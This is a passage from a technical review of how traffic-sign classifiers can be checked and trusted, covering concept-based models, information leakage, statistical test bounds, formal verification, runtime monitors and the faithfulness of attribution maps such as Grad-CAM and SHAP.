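In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) generated 7,227 images of 64 by 64 pixels, each combining a shape, a colour scheme and a symbol on a random background. The set includes blue diamond-shaped stop signs and yellow triangular 100 km/h speed-limit signs. The octagons carry many different symbols, so a detector trained on these images cannot use the word STOP to recognise an octagon.

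The team attaches its concept outputs to an ordinary network after training. Each output is a linear probe on a hidden layer, trained like a concept activation vector while the network's weights stay fixed. These outputs can be used to check rules such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". Schwalbe had developed similar checks for object detectors in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods* (2022), with rules such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". If the hidden layers indicate an eye but the detector reports no obstacle, something is probably wrong. In her experiments, such checks uncovered a substantial number of errors.

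Dankworth and colleagues use the rules to search for faults. Concept outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the rules need a logic with intermediate values. "Red and octagonal" takes the smaller of the two values, so 0.9 for red and 0.8 for octagonal give 0.8. A program can then calculate which small pixel changes would break a rule. For "red and octagonal implies stop sign", it looks for an image that the network still represents as red and octagonal but no longer classifies as a stop sign. For "not octagonal implies not a stop sign", it can find an image that the network still classifies as a stop sign although the octagon output has dropped. In an ordinary adversarial attack, that image would count as a success for the network because the class is correct.

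#### Robustness and shortcuts

The team retrained five kinds of network on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, using either the rule-based attack or a standard one that only tries to change the class. They then tested how well the retrained networks withstood the standard attack. To test for shortcuts, they trained other networks on GTSRB images with a small square pasted at the left edge, in a different colour for each class. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect classifier. The shortcut scores are for the original images.

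| Network | Shortcut: before retraining | Shortcut: standard attack | Shortcut: rule attack | Robustness: standard attack | Robustness: rule attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.906 | 0.822 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.788 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.667 | 0.664 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.943 | 0.938 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.866 | 0.689 |

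Without retraining, no network scored above 0.114 under attack, so both methods helped a great deal. The standard method gave more protection, as expected, since the test used the standard attack. Against the shortcut, the rules added at most 0.02, and most of the improvement came from retraining on attacked images of any kind. Dankworth and colleagues also tried an attack that pushed images towards obeying the rules, and it did about as well as the standard one. The small advantage therefore seems to come from breaking the rules. However, a five-pixel square is an easy shortcut to remove, and the team leaves more realistic ones as an open question.

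The concept outputs for symbols are a weak point. Before retraining, their average F1 scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.65 across the networks, while those for shape and colour averaged at least 0.988 in every network. In the vision transformer, the output for the STOP lettering scored only 0.196, so a rule that includes this lettering is mostly a check of shape and colour. Retraining can also make the concept outputs obsolete. In the VGG-16 network, the average for symbols fell from 0.65 to 0.015 after rule-based retraining, so an engineer would have to fit the outputs again after every update.

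People can also write the rules incorrectly. One rule in the paper's appendix defines a "no entry" sign as any sign that is round and white with a red border, which also describes every speed limit sign. Even when the rules are correct, obeying them proves little. As the team points out, a network satisfies "red and octagonal implies stop sign" if it never detects an octagon, so networks that rely on a shortcut can score highly.

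### Information that leaks through the concepts

A concept value can contain more information than its name suggests, which researchers call leakage. For example, a concept predictor might output 0.97 for "white" on roadworks signs and 0.93 on yield signs. Both values mean yes, but the label predictor can use the difference to separate the classes and ignore the construction-site symbol. Identifying one of 43 classes takes up to $\log_2 43$, or about 5.4, bits of information. A yes or no carries at most one bit, while a single unrounded number can carry all 5.4.

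Joint training encourages leakage because it rewards the concept predictor for encoding anything that helps predict the class. But *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found leakage without joint training too, and the obvious countermeasures did not remove it. Long concept lists make leakage easier. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if a linear classifier can separate the classes using $d$ features, then a number of random concepts proportional to $d$ will, with high probability, also separate them. A bottleneck model can therefore be accurate even if its concepts are meaningless. The paper proposes splitting the decision into a tree with a small set of concepts at each of its $m$ branching points, which multiplies the number of random concepts needed by $m$.

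#### Measuring leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about the class from leakage about other concepts. For the class, *CBM-Bench* (2026) compares the information in a predicted concept $c_i$ with that in its true value $c_i^*$:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(c_i, y) - I(c_i^*, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $I$ is the information that the concept contains about the class $y$, and $H(y)$ is the total information needed to identify the class. A score of zero means that the prediction contains no more information about the class than the true concept would.

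*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.052 for leakage about the class in a standard bottleneck model and 0.098 in a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a whole vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how such models regain accuracy by letting uninterpretable information through. A third design, ECBM, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the class from the image and not from the concepts. A low score therefore doesn't show that the concepts determine the class.

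*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a more direct test for leakage. It shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that they no longer carry information about the image or its class, and retrains the model. If the retrained model still classifies well, information must be leaking. The paper's own model, which accounts for dependencies between concepts, showed no sign of leakage. A label-free model, which gets its concepts without human annotation, leaked strongly because its final stage uses unrounded values.

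For traffic signs, leakage is probably the easiest objection to answer. Costa de Araujo and colleagues round the concept values to remove the decimals that can carry extra information, though this loses some accuracy. The modular design of Heidemann and colleagues may be even better, because it trains each concept separately, without rewarding class prediction, and its nearest-code rule has no weights that could be trained to use a difference between 0.97 and 0.93. It can therefore keep the unrounded values, which raised its accuracy from 96.01% to 97.66%.

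However, fixing the rules that map concepts to classes does not guarantee good concepts. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies reasoning shortcuts, in which a model reaches high accuracy with poor concepts even though people supplied these rules. On GTSRB, a network could base "octagonal" on the lettering and "STOP lettering" on the outline, and neither the labels nor the rules would reveal the swap.

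### Misread concepts on unfamiliar signs

Swapped or borrowed concepts do no harm as long as concepts appear in their usual combinations. Ngo and colleagues tested what happens when they don't, using computer-drawn birds from 50 classes, each with a unique combination of five parts. They withheld ten classes from training. The program had a correct table of the parts for all 50 classes and issued a "certificate" only if exactly one class matched the parts the network detected.

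On the unfamiliar birds, 93% of the certificates from a jointly trained bottleneck model were wrong. The model had learned to infer parts from one another. If a certain beak usually came with a certain wing in training, it tended to predict that wing whenever it detected the beak. The resulting code matched that of a familiar bird, so checking it against the table did not reveal the error. The model's accuracy for tails fell to 26%, from at least 94% for every part on familiar classes.

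Using a separate network for each part reduced the share of wrong certificates only to 33%, because each network still received the whole image. The share fell to 5.6% when the team also trained these networks only on visible parts and ignored readings of parts that a separate detector could not find. This suggests that easy-to-collect class-level labels, which name a part even when it is hidden, cause many of the wrong certificates. The best design gave each network only a cut-out of its own part. It certified 52% of the images, and only 0.4% of those certificates were wrong.

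The same design still failed on real signs from the Mapillary collection. It reduced the share of wrong certificates for unfamiliar signs from 99.8% to 67%, and most of the remaining errors were misread pictograms. Nearly every unfamiliar sign differed from another sign by only one entry. A larger difference did not help much, because misreadings were not independent. All 29 certificates in which two separate readings ruled out the nearest alternative were wrong. In 16 of them, one network had misread both the pictogram and the text.

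A classifier for a fixed list of German signs would face this problem only when the authorities introduce a new sign or the car crosses a border. For familiar classes, Ngo and colleagues found that the concept table made the classifier neither more accurate nor more robust than an ordinary network trained under comparable conditions. A manufacturer that adopts named concepts for such a list should therefore expect clearer requirements and easier fault-finding, but not fewer misread signs.

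## The case for relying on testing and monitoring instead of explanation

If named concepts don't reduce the number of misread signs, a manufacturer may reasonably question whether it needs to explain its classifier. It could instead measure how often the classifier is wrong, limit the harm a wrong answer can do, and watch for failures on the road. On this view, the manufacturer can justify using a classifier by its measured behaviour, and explaining how it works is optional.

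### The argument from medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. They had good evidence that both drugs worked. Theory has been a less reliable guide. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed this was false. Defenders of black-box tools in medicine conclude that regulators should approve each tool only for tasks on which it has been tested. They also argue that choosing a less accurate tool because people can understand it harms patients.

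A well-known argument for inspecting how models work concerns a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true in its data because hospitals sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used the ratings to allocate intensive care would have turned away asthma patients who needed it. The researchers therefore preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight given to asthma. Defenders of testing reply that the network correctly predicted deaths under normal care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who received intensive care.

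The argument is strongest where nobody understands the causes, and its defenders accept that an engineer should be able to explain why a bridge will hold. Traffic signs are more like bridges, since people designed them and know exactly what makes a sign a stop sign. In medicine, a doctor also usually checks a tool's output before it affects the patient. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the medical debate, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against all unexplained tools. A sign classifier that sends its output to a planning module without a human check is autonomous in this sense.

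### Researchers who judge by behaviour

Researchers in automated driving more often work without explanations than argue against them. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues come close to making that argument in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016). They mention methods that give reasons for a network's decisions, but hold that safety ultimately depends on whether the learned component behaves correctly.

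Salako and Muhammad rely on records of past successes and failures, which they say can strongly support a claim of reliability (*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, 2026). Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg give a reason to be wary of human descriptions (*Deep Learning Classifiers for Automated Driving*, 2021). People think of road signs in terms of shape and colour, but the classifier may use other features, so they measure which signs the trained network treats as similar.

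### What a perfect test score proves

Suppose a classifier misreads a fraction $p$ of all signs. The probability that it gets $n$ independent signs right is $(1-p)^n$. If that probability is below 5%, a test without errors rules out this value of $p$ with 95% confidence. The largest value that the test doesn't rule out satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

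| Independent signs, all classified correctly | Error rate shown, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 421 | below 1 in 140 |
| 12,630 | below 1 in 4,200 |
| 300,000 | below 1 in 100,000 |
| 30,000,000 | below 1 in 10,000,000 |

A perfect score on GTSRB's 12,630 test images would therefore show only that the error rate is below about 1 in 4,200, and even that assumes the images are independent. They aren't, because they show just 421 physical signs. If a classifier misreads one image of a faded sign, it will probably misread the next one too. A common approximation for $n$ images in groups of $m$, where errors within a group have correlation $\rho$, gives the equivalent number of independent images:

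$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 30 images per sign and a correlation of 0.5 between them, GTSRB's test set is equivalent to about 815 independent images, so a perfect score would show that the error rate is below about 1 in 270.

Counting video frames makes a bound of one in ten million look easier to reach than it is. A camera that records 30 frames a second collects 30 million frames in less than twelve days, but if the car passes one new sign a minute, those frames show fewer than 17,000 signs. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each passed 100 signs a day would need 300 days to pass 30 million, and cars on regular routes would mostly pass the same ones again. People would also need 250,000 hours to check the classifier's answers for 30 million signs, at 30 seconds each.

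This assumes the classifier makes no mistakes. A single error raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the test would need 47 million signs instead of 30 million.

An average error rate can also hide a high error rate in one operating condition, so engineers test each condition separately. GTSRB's images were all taken in daylight, so even a perfect score would not measure accuracy at night. Testing 43 types of sign in three kinds of light and four kinds of weather gives 516 combinations. To show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 for each, a manufacturer would need 3,000 independent signs per combination, or about 1.5 million in total. In practice, it has to choose the combinations that matter most, such as stop signs at night in the rain.

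### From misread images to crashes

A classifier's error rate per image differs from the car's crash rate. The car films an approaching sign many times, so its software can use the other frames to correct an error in one. Even if the car misses a stop sign completely, it will crash only if something is in its way and nobody brakes in time. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that their calculations don't yet connect a classifier's error rate to the danger from the whole vehicle, which also depends on how often a situation occurs and how severe its consequences are.

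A simple version of the missing link for stop signs would be

$$\text{dangerous events per km} = \text{stop signs per km} \times P(\text{misread in every frame}) \times P(\text{other safeguards fail} \mid \text{misread})$$

If a car passes one stop sign every 10 km, persistently misreads one in 1,000, and has other safeguards that fail in one of every 100 such cases, it will have one dangerous event per million kilometres. These inputs are invented, but *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rate as an example target. The failure rate of the other safeguards is the hardest input to measure, because it concerns only situations in which the camera has already failed.

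Even the word "error" needs a careful definition. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm give example requirements for a detector that checks whether a car is on a road where the driver may take their hands off the wheel. The detector must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five outputs a second, ten hours produce 180,000 outputs, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong. The two limits are compatible if "one false classification" means one unbroken run of wrong outputs, but that run could then last six minutes.

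### Finding the likely confusions

Among 43 classes there are 43 × 42 = 1,806 ways to mistake one sign for another. Agarwal and colleagues rank them without using any test images. For each class, they collect the 43 scores that the network gives to each training image and summarise them by their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the scores vary together. They then calculate the Bhattacharyya distance between each pair of classes $a$ and $b$:

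$$d_{ab} = \frac{1}{8}(\mu_a-\mu_b)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_a-\mu_b) + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{|\Sigma|}{\sqrt{|\Sigma_a||\Sigma_b|}}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{\Sigma_a+\Sigma_b}{2}$$

The distance is small if two classes get similar scores that vary in similar ways. The team converts it into a vulnerability, $1 - d_{ab}/d_{\max}$, and labels the top quarter of confusions "high" and the bottom quarter "low".

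The network misclassified 388 of 10,000 GTSRB test images. Of these errors, 284 were confusions ranked high, 103 were ranked in the middle half, and one was ranked low. Engineers can therefore use the ranking to decide where to collect more test images. The ranking measures how likely a confusion is, so engineers still have to judge how dangerous it would be.

#### Letting several classifiers vote

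The same team added classifiers for the sign's shape and colour, and specialised ones for groups such as danger signs. If these disagree with the main classifier, the system gives no answer. Like the concept models, this design uses shape and colour, but only to catch errors, not to explain the decision.

The vote withheld an answer for 561 of the 10,000 images. It stopped 323 of the 388 errors, at the cost of 238 correct answers. Among the answers it did give, the error rate was 0.69%, down from 3.88%. The team also repeated the test with altered images. The counts below follow from its published percentages:

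| Test images | Errors by the main classifier | Stopped by the vote | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 388 | 323 | 65 |
| Changed contrast | 415 | 367 | 48 |
| Changed brightness | 704 | 589 | 115 |
| Blurred | 565 | 463 | 102 |
| Noisy | 788 | 592 | 196 |

Noise doubled the number of errors and tripled the number that got past the vote. The classifiers also tended to fail together on similar signs. On the original images, the vote stopped 94% of the errors in the middle half of the ranking but only 79% of those ranked high. Multiplying the classifiers' separate error rates would therefore make the vote look much safer than it is.

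Withholding an answer also leaves the car without a reading of the sign. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a car with partial automation could switch the function off or hand control to the driver. For a car without a driver, they say only that finding a safe response would require a detailed study of the hazards.

### Proving that small changes don't matter

A test checks one image at a time, whereas formal verification can cover every image in a region. Since an image classifier has no formal specification, Huang and colleagues settle for a narrower property. They take one image and a region of images around it that a human would label the same way, and try to prove that the network gives the whole region one class. In the commonest version, each pixel value $x_i$ may change by at most $\epsilon$, and the score $z_c$ of the right class must stay ahead of every other score $z_k$:

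$$z_c(x') > z_k(x') \quad \text{for all } k \neq c \text{ and all } x' \text{ with } |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon$$

Even if each of the 6,912 values in a 48 by 48 colour image can only go up by one, go down by one or stay the same, there are about $10^{3298}$ possible images, too many for any test to cover.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools calculate bounds on each unit's output, layer by layer, and split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. Suppose the right class leads by $2 - h + x$, where $x$ lies between −1 and 3 and $h$ is $x$ with negative values replaced by zero. If a program treats $h$ and $x$ separately, its lower bound on the lead is 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, which doesn't prove that the right class always wins. If it splits the problem at zero, the lead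 is exactly 2 for positive $x$ and at least 1 for negative $x$, which does prove it. But each split can double the number of cases.

#### The state of the tools

The 2026 competition had 3,618 tasks, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two people at Stony Brook University built it in two months using the AI programming tool Claude Code. Size alone no longer rules out verifying a network, since one of the image classifiers had 138 million weights.

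The tools can be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample, while the winner gave one. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the boundary between two classes may not hold in the car. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition benchmark of three traffic-sign networks trained on GTSRB, built by two researchers in Timișoara. The networks are binarised, so most or all of their weights are restricted to +1 or −1 to save memory and energy. For each network, the researchers picked three test images and five values of $\epsilon$, from 1 to 15, which gives 45 tasks with eight minutes allowed for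 each.

Settling all 45 would be a technical achievement, but the results would apply to only nine pictures. They also wouldn't cover the changes that drivers worry about most. Snow or a sticker changes some pixels by far more than 15 steps, and a slight turn of the camera moves every edge in the image. Huang and colleagues designed their framework to allow for scratches and changes in angle or light, but someone has to describe each change mathematically before a program can check it.

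### Monitors that check the classifier on the road

A runtime monitor checks the classifier while the car is driving. A simple monitor for unfamiliar inputs uses the last-layer geometry that Papyan and colleagues studied. It stores the average feature vector of each class and rejects any image whose features are too far from all of them. Engineers set the cut-off using images kept out of training. If the monitor rejects 1% of ordinary signs, a car that passes 1,000 signs a day will have ten false alarms. A looser cut-off reduces false alarms but accepts more unfamiliar images. The monitor also misses an error if the network maps an image close to the wrong class's average.

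Many designs monitor the classifier's own confidence. In Abbaspour and colleagues' example, the car must alert the driver and start to slow down within a tenth of a second if the detector's confidence drops below 0.80. This works only if confidence drops when the detector is wrong. Brunner and colleagues found the highest possible softmax values on some misclassified signs, so no confidence threshold would have caught those errors.

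In *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021) add a final layer that reorders a network's class scores whenever their order breaks a written rule. The layer keeps the network's top class if the rules allow it. They prove that the corrected output always obeys the rules, provided that the rules don't contradict one another. The layer takes less than a millisecond however large the network is, because it uses only the class scores.

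One example is an aircraft system whose inputs are five numbers, such as the distance and angle to another aircraft. An engineer can write a rule that "clear of conflict" must not score highest if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A rule for a camera image would have to begin "if the picture shows a stop sign", and nobody can write that condition in terms of pixels, which is why the classifier is needed. A rule could refer to the car's map instead, but it would then be only as reliable as the map.

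### Maps and other sensors

Redundancy helps most when the sources fail for different reasons. If a camera misreads one sign in 1,000 and the map is wrong about one in 1,000, both fail on one sign in a million, provided the failures are independent. They may not be independent if the mapping company used a similar classifier to build the map, because the same faded sign could cause both errors.

Abbaspour and colleagues combine satellite positioning, a camera and radar, and compare the car's position with a detailed map. Their detector gives a failing sensor less weight and slows the car if the combined confidence stays too low. This suits their task of establishing what road the car is on. There are fewer alternatives to the camera for reading a sign, because radar can't read the digits on a speed limit. A map can supply a permanent limit, but it is least likely to include a new roadworks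 sign.

### When the road differs from the test

A test result applies only to conditions like those in the test. Kaulen and colleagues report that the most accurate of the three binarised networks classified 96.45% of German test images correctly, but only 88.17% of Belgian and 81.50% of Chinese ones, even though the comparison included only signs whose classes also exist in the German set. Its error rate was about five times as high on the Chinese images as on the German ones, and testing it on more German images would not have revealed this.

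Supporters of testing would reply that the manufacturer should test the car in each country before allowing it to drive there. This is sensible, but conditions also change within a country. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the time between significant changes in the software or its surroundings, and somebody has to assess the classifier again after each such change.

They also calculated what happens if an assessor has some doubt that successive results are independent. To be conservative, they considered every set of prior beliefs that fits the assessor's evidence and reported the most pessimistic conclusion. Each success raises the assessor's confidence at first, but after a long enough run, confidence falls and eventually approaches zero, because an unreliable classifier could also produce such a run during a long stretch of easy driving. In this worst case, collecting more data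 doesn't compensate for a lack of variety in the data.

#### Records of failures

The level of detail in the records also matters. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Their assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor fails less than about once in nine billion decisions. The monitor makes roughly 900 billion decisions without a failure, then fails once. If the record shows only that the monitor failed, about ten billion further successes restore the assessor's confidence to 95%. If the record also includes the type of failure, the assessor needs about ten trillion, so the less detailed record makes the assessor far too optimistic.

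The difference arises because a good monitor might almost never make one of the two mistakes, so seeing that mistake is strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. When the type of mistake is unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend doing the calculation for every possible combination of types and keeping the worst result. A sign classifier has 1,806 types of failure instead of two, so recording only "misread sign" may lose even more information.

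Someone also has to find out that a failure occurred. If a monitor triggers the brakes and no collision follows, this doesn't show the braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, usually in a simulation, and the answer depends on how accurate the simulation is.

### Rare triggers and unknown causes

If a condition affects one sign in a million, a random test of 12,630 signs has about a 1.3% chance of including it. Supporters of testing can answer that such a condition adds at most one in a million to the error rate, which may be acceptable. This argument holds for conditions that occur naturally, but an attacker who has planted a trigger can put it on as many signs as they like.

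Testing also doesn't reveal why a classifier failed, but engineers can experiment to find conditions that make it fail. For example, they can darken a picture of a 30 sign until the classifier reads it as an 80. They then know which condition to avoid or add to the training data, even if they don't know which features caused the error. Similarly, doctors can stop prescribing a drug to patients who react badly to it without knowing what causes the reaction.

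But if a manufacturer retrains the network after using 30 million signs to show an error rate below one in ten million, it has to start the test again, unless it has evidence that the retraining changed only what it was meant to repair. The modular design of Heidemann and colleagues would reduce this retesting.

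## Whether explanations report what the network really computes

Tests can reveal the conditions in which a classifier misreads a sign, but they may not show which features it used. To find those features, many engineers would use an attribution map, which marks the parts of the image that supposedly led to the prediction. These maps can be made for networks that are already trained, and anyone can view them. But a map can look sensible without being faithful to what the network computed, so people can't judge its faithfulness by eye.

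### How Grad-CAM makes a map

Grad-CAM uses the maps of activations in the last convolutional layer, which still have rows and columns like the image. AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022), in *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, describe the steps. For a class with score $y_c$, the program calculates how much the score would change with each activation $A^k_{ij}$ in map $k$. It averages these values over all $Z$ positions to get one weight for the map, adds up the weighted maps, and replaces negative results with zero:

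$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Suppose a layer has only two maps with four positions each, and their weights for "stop" are 0.5 and −0.25:

| Position | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Top right | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
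| Bottom right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The software stretches the result over the photograph and colours it, so the bottom left would be highlighted. The highlight means that the strongest activations there belong to a map that tends to raise the score for "stop". It doesn't show what the network detected there, or that the score would fall by 2 if somebody painted over that corner. The coloured image also leaves out the evidence against "stop" at the top left.

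The location is also less precise than it looks. The last convolutional layer in IDSIA's network has 6 by 6 positions, so the picture would show each one as a patch 8 pixels wide. But each activation depends on an area of 28 by 28 pixels, about a third of the image. For the bottom-left patch, this area extends past the centre of the image and would normally include some of the letters on a stop sign.

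### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are parts of the image and the payout is the class score. The program hides some parts and records the score $v(S)$ with only the parts in the set $S$ visible. The credit for part $i$ is the amount it adds, averaged over every order in which the $n$ parts could appear:

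$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Suppose the score for "stop" is 1 with everything hidden, 7 with only the octagonal outline visible, 5 with only the lettering, and 8 with both. If the outline appears first, it adds 6 and the lettering adds 1. If the lettering appears first, it adds 4 and the outline adds 3. Averaged over the two orders, the outline contributes 4.5 and the lettering 2.5. These contributions add up to 7, the difference between the scores for the fully visible and fully hidden sign. The contributions add up to this difference for every image and every network, a property called completeness.

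If the letters fade, the score will drop by 1, from 8 to 7, because the outline is still there. An engineer could easily mistake the 2.5 for the size of that drop.

With 20 parts there are more than a million combinations, so programs usually estimate the average from a sample. *ShapBPT* (2026) tests how the choice of parts affects the maps, using an artificial model whose output is the visible share of an object's pixels, so the correct credit for every pixel is known. On 574 photographs, parts that followed the content of the image gave better maps than parts that ignored it, with the same amount of computation.

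Even a perfect map of this kind shows only which regions of the input matter. Lee and colleagues point out in their survey of concept-based methods that this doesn't explain what happens inside the model.

### Why not "stop"?

AlRegib and Prabhushankar give an example from CURE-TSR, a collection with 14 types of traffic sign. They used Contrast-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that starts from a loss comparing two classes instead of from one class score. It is meant to explain why the network chose one class rather than another. They gave the network a sign that forbids a turn and asked why it wasn't a stop sign. The map highlighted the bottom-left corner, whereas most people would say that the word STOP is missing.

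AlRegib and Prabhushankar attribute this to the dataset. The stop sign is the only one of the 14 signs with its shape (they call it hexagonal, though it has eight sides). They conclude that the network had learned to check for a straight side at the bottom left and to rule out "stop" when that side was missing.

If this interpretation is right, the explanation is faithful, and it surprises people only because they learned about stop signs differently. One slanted edge was enough to separate the stop sign from the other 13 classes, so the network didn't need the letters. A map that highlighted where the letters should have been would have looked more convincing, but it would have been wrong about what the network used.

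However, a surprising map may not show what the network really computes. AlRegib and Prabhushankar inferred the missing edge from the highlighted corner and the list of classes, and they report no test on an altered sign. Such a test could compare the network's scores for "stop" on two drawn stop signs, one with a squared-off corner and one with no letters. If only the squared-off corner lowered the score, that would be good evidence for their account.

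Knowing this would also be useful for safety. GTSRB has only one octagonal class too, so a network trained on it could learn the same rule. A car using that network might then miss a stop sign if a hedge hid one corner, or stop for a blank octagonal board.

### Randomisation tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed that saliency maps should at least change when a network loses what it has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers one layer after another, from the last layer to the first, and recomputed the maps after each step. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others as trained. The networks included small classifiers for handwritten digits and clothing, and Inception v3, a large classifier for photographs.

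Another test used a network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, because the labels it learned have nothing to do with the pictures. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients, which measure how much the class score changes with each pixel, passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation works like the plain gradient method but discards negative values on the way back through the network. It failed because its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies these maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes both methods as essentially edge detectors.

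An explanation method that acts as an edge detector would be particularly misleading for traffic signs. It would trace the outline, border and digits, which are what an engineer hopes to see, even if the network had learned nothing.

#### What counts as a change

The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. This method moves in a straight line from a reference image $x'$, usually black, to the real image $x$. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the difference between the two images:

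$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the image, so the image's shapes show through even when the gradients are meaningless. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird after randomising several blocks of layers, but the signs of the values were scrambled almost as soon as the last layers were random. The method therefore looks sensitive to randomisation only if researchers keep the signs instead of comparing just the sizes of the values.

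*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) accepts that a good method should depend on the weights but argues that methods can fail the randomisation test for other reasons. It also cites findings that a method's performance can depend on the model and task. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), all the methods that left the gradients unmodified, including DeepLift SHAP (a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks), were sensitive to randomised weights.

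These disputes concern methods that fail the tests. Passing proves little, because a program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would also pass. The tests are still worth running because they take little effort and rule out some bad methods, but the NIST team reports no such tests for its class encodings.

### Removing the important pixels

Deletion tests check how a map ranks the pixels. They remove the highest-ranked pixels first and record how quickly the class probability falls. The score is the area under the curve of probability against pixels removed, so lower is better. Insertion tests add pixels to an empty image in the same order. The score is again the area under the curve, but a higher score is better because the probability should rise quickly.

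*AgroVisNet* (2026) reports both tests for a classifier of plant diseases, averaged over 200 images, and includes a control that removes or adds pixels in random order:

| Test | Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ | Random order | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.932 and 0.925 | 0.902 | higher |
| Deletion | 0.356 and 0.340 | 0.225 | lower |

The maps did slightly better than chance on insertion and clearly worse than chance on deletion. The paper attributes the deletion result to the leaf filling most of the picture, which leaves plenty of evidence after the highlighted region is removed. The same could happen with GTSRB, where traffic signs also fill most of the picture. Random deletion may also do more damage because it leaves holes across the whole picture rather than in one place. Without the random control, readers could easily have mistaken 0.356 for a respectable score.

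#### What to put in the gap

A program can't remove a pixel without putting something in its place. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods with over 2,000 photographs. They replaced the deleted pixels with black, average colours, noise, shuffled pixels and several other substitutes, and the ranking of the methods changed depending on which substitute they used.

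Two tests of which input matters more can disagree without either being wrong, even for a linear model. Take $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 5$. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 5, so $x_2$ looks more important. But adding the same amount of noise to either input changes the output three times as much for $x_1$ as for $x_2$, so $x_1$ looks more important.

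Insertion tests gave a more stable ranking, but the stability came from a flaw in the test. Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the score came from images very unlike normal photographs, because the test starts with nothing but filling. The network also confidently assigned classes to most of the images that contained only filling, so the starting point wasn't neutral either.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that aren't equivalent. Some use completeness as a measure, but methods that guarantee completeness pass this test automatically.

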